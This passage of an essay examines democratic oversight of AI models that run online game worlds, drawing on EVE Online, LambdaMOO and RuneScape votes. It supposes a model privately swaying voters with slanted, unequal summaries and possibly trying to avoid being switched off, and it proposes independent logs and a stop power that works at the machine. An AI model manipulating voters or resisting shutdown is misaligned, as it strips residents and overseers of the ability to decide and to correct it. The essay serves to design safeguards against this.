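EVE Online's delegates see the plans that CCP shows them and can't discuss most of them in public. In a model-run world, an overseer could ask the model what it had done and why, and get a long answer at once, which would be more than any council has had. But an overseer whose only source is the model depends on it as much as the delegates depend on CCP, and a model can be wrong without intending to mislead, as Aura was about the Albatross.

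The overseer therefore needs records that the model doesn't write. Chen and colleagues logged every change and every judgment, so that anyone could recalculate the scores and dispute a ruling. The logs in *Orchestrated Reality* are content-addressed, which means that the system calculates each entry's label from its contents, and the label no longer matches if someone alters the entry. Such logs would have helped in the SamIAm case, where residents still disagreed two years later about whether there had been a stand-in accuser. The logs would be of little use to overseers who couldn't read them, so a council would need either technical members or money to hire technical help.

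Companies can also leave residents unsure what kind of system they are dealing with. PC Gamer's *EVE Online rolls out 'AI-powered assistance feature' for new players* quoted CCP's February statement that Aura Guidance "is not generative AI". CCP's description that month referred to language models that sometimes make things up, and in August Moufarek and Bolton wrote that the system used Gemini, Google's family of generative models. CCP may have meant that Aura creates no art or game content, or may have changed the software in between. Either way, a player who relied on the February statement would have got the wrong idea. An overseer should be entitled to know which model is running, what instructions it has and when either of them changes.

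### Blocs, and an administrator that can persuade

Organised groups do well in elections that most people ignore. In 2026, Goonswarm won three of the ten elected seats on EVE's council with a fifth of the ballots. Having a model as administrator would not change this, and could make it worse if agents had their own accounts. EVE gives one vote to each paid account that is old enough, and requires candidates, but not voters, to prove who they are. If DeepMind's agents ever join the live game, Fenris will have to decide whether their accounts can vote, and whether a player who runs twenty agents gets twenty votes.

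Groups could also influence the model directly. In a comment on Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics*, a post on the company's forum for game developers, one person worried that cheaters would break the rules on purpose so that the software would close a game they disliked. Tchinek used the same tactic against LambdaMOO's arbitrators by turning a sensible rule against the people it protected. Flattery and pleading may work too. Berlaimont and colleagues were concerned enough to test their judge against eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, jokes and compliments.

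A model could also influence the voters. In experiments, conversations with AI systems have shifted people's political opinions. That doesn't show that a model could change people's votes on the rules of a world where they spend every evening, and residents who know an issue well may be harder to persuade. But persuading a small share of voters can change the result of a close vote. Sailing, the new skill in Old School RuneScape, passed its 70 per cent threshold by one or two points, so it would have failed if some 1,600 to 3,200 of its 161,381 voters had changed sides.

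No operator in the record could talk to every voter separately. When Jagex wants players to approve something, it publishes a post that opponents can read and answer. A model that helps residents all day could discuss a coming vote with each of them in private and describe it differently every time, and nobody would see the whole campaign. It could even sway the result without trying to, by giving thousands of people a slightly favourable summary. The safest rule is probably to let a model that administers a world give voters only a fixed, public description of a proposal, with arguments written by supporters and opponents. Overseers could test this by asking the model about the vote from ordinary accounts and comparing its answers.

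### A vote to stop

The shutdown petition that LambdaMOO's wizards offered in 1996 was a poor bargaining tool, but unlike every other ballot, nobody could reinterpret it, because anyone could see whether LambdaMOO was still running. If a ballot called for a fair jail, wizards had wide discretion in building it.

This suggests that overseers should first secure the power to stop a model, because that power depends least on the model's cooperation. A person should be able to stop the model at the machine or the hosting company, without sending the model a request. Then nobody needs to know beforehand whether a model would try to avoid being switched off.

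Residents could also lose much less by stopping a model than they would have by shutting down LambdaMOO. The wizards did not let residents vote to replace them, so the choice was between the wizards' rule and no LambdaMOO. A model is easier to replace. Residents could vote to switch it off and keep the world, with a few human administrators, a simpler program or an earlier version of the model running it instead. If the world had been saved every night, they could also undo the model's recent changes, although they would lose whatever they had built since the last copy. Because residents could use such a vote without losing their world, an operator would have to take it more seriously than the wizards had to take theirs.

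The operator would still have to honour the result. Players can close Aura Guidance on their own screens, but only CCP decides whether it stays in the game. CCP also chose to test it by whether new players keep playing, so a system that kept newcomers but annoyed everyone else could pass.

### What AI companies have asked the public

A few AI companies have consulted the public on how their models should behave, which raises the same questions on a much larger scale. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed the Democracy Levels framework for comparing such efforts. It rates how far an organisation has handed a decision to a democratic process. At the lowest level the organisation decides alone, further up it consults the public, and higher still the public's decision binds it. The paper cited Meta's community forums and a project by Anthropic, which makes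 the Claude models, as promising first steps.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants used an online tool called Polis to write statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and improve its own answers. About half of the ideas matched those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic trained one model on each list, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and did about as well as the other at maths and language.

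Nothing obliged Anthropic to use the public's list in its products, though in 2024 it added a principle on respect for disabled people to Claude's constitution and credited this research for it. The company's staff also decided which statements to leave out, which to merge and how to word the principles. That was sensible, because raw statements overlap and contradict one another, but it gave the staff the kind of discretion that LambdaMOO's wizards had when they turned a petition into a program.

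In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. It said from the start that the results would not be binding for the time being. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants could see that OpenAI changed some passages in response, but the company decided which ones.

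Measured against the six powers, both exercises let members of the public raise matters but not decide or block anything. Both would come near the bottom of the Democracy Levels scale. EVE's council has more access than either group had, because delegates serve for a year and can ask what happened to their suggestions. Any such rating also needs a date, since LambdaMOO would have scored well in 1995 but lost most of its score in May 1996 because of a single post.

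A company could bind itself without giving the public control of everything. Before a survey, it could promise to adopt any change to a particular section that 70 per cent of a random sample supported after discussion, unless an outside reviewer found the change unsafe or illegal. Jagex had already designed Warding but refused to add it after it missed the pass mark, which shows that a company can keep such a promise when it has named the threshold in advance. Jagex later changed the pass mark, though, and that is a reason to let someone outside the company enforce the promise, for example through a contract with the organisation that runs the survey.

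### Are games too easy to leave?

We may be able to learn from games about systems that people can't avoid, even though many games are small and people choose to play them. LambdaMOO had a few thousand characters, but Facebook had more than a billion users when it held its last vote, and it ignored the result. Leaving isn't always easy either, since a resident loses a house and most of his friends, and some of Roblox's creators stand to lose income. Moufarek and Bolton quote Pétursson as hoping to learn in EVE how people and AI can live together before the question arises in real life.

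The objection is right that most residents could leave, and that this did much of the work when operators backed down. CCP returned to spaceships after losing about 8 per cent of its accounts. Where people can't afford to leave, the strongest check in the record is missing, so a council that worked in a game might achieve less there. Suppose that a delivery company puts a model in charge of its 2,000 drivers' routes, shifts and complaints, and that the drivers elect a council. Each lesson would change:

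1. A technical change can cost people their livelihood. If a new routing method adds an unpaid hour to some drivers' days, they can't shrug and play something else, so the company should give notice and let them object before it takes effect.
2. A wrong interpretation does damage while people argue about it. If drivers win a ten-hour limit and the model doesn't count waiting time, somebody has to be able to suspend its reading until a person has ruled on it.
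3. The company can take back its concessions more safely, because few drivers will resign over them. The council's rights would need to be in a contract or a law that the company can't change alone.
4. Drivers can't easily find out by trying a competitor whether the model treats them badly. The council would need its own access to the records, and permission to tell the drivers what it found.
5. People who lose a vote have to live with it. Sunny could have gone elsewhere if LambdaMOO's voters had expelled her, but a driver needs protection from a ballot, or a persuasive model, that turns the majority against him.
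6. Nobody would vote to shut down the system that pays their wages. A vote to stop the model is useful only if the company has staff ready to do its work the next morning.

Law already fills some of these gaps. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to tell users why they have removed content or suspended an account. Qualified staff must also supervise decisions on the resulting complaints, so platforms can't leave them entirely to software. A company can't cancel these duties with a post, as the wizards did with theirs. The Act lets users contest decisions already made, but it gives them no vote on what the rules should be or on whether a model should enforce them.
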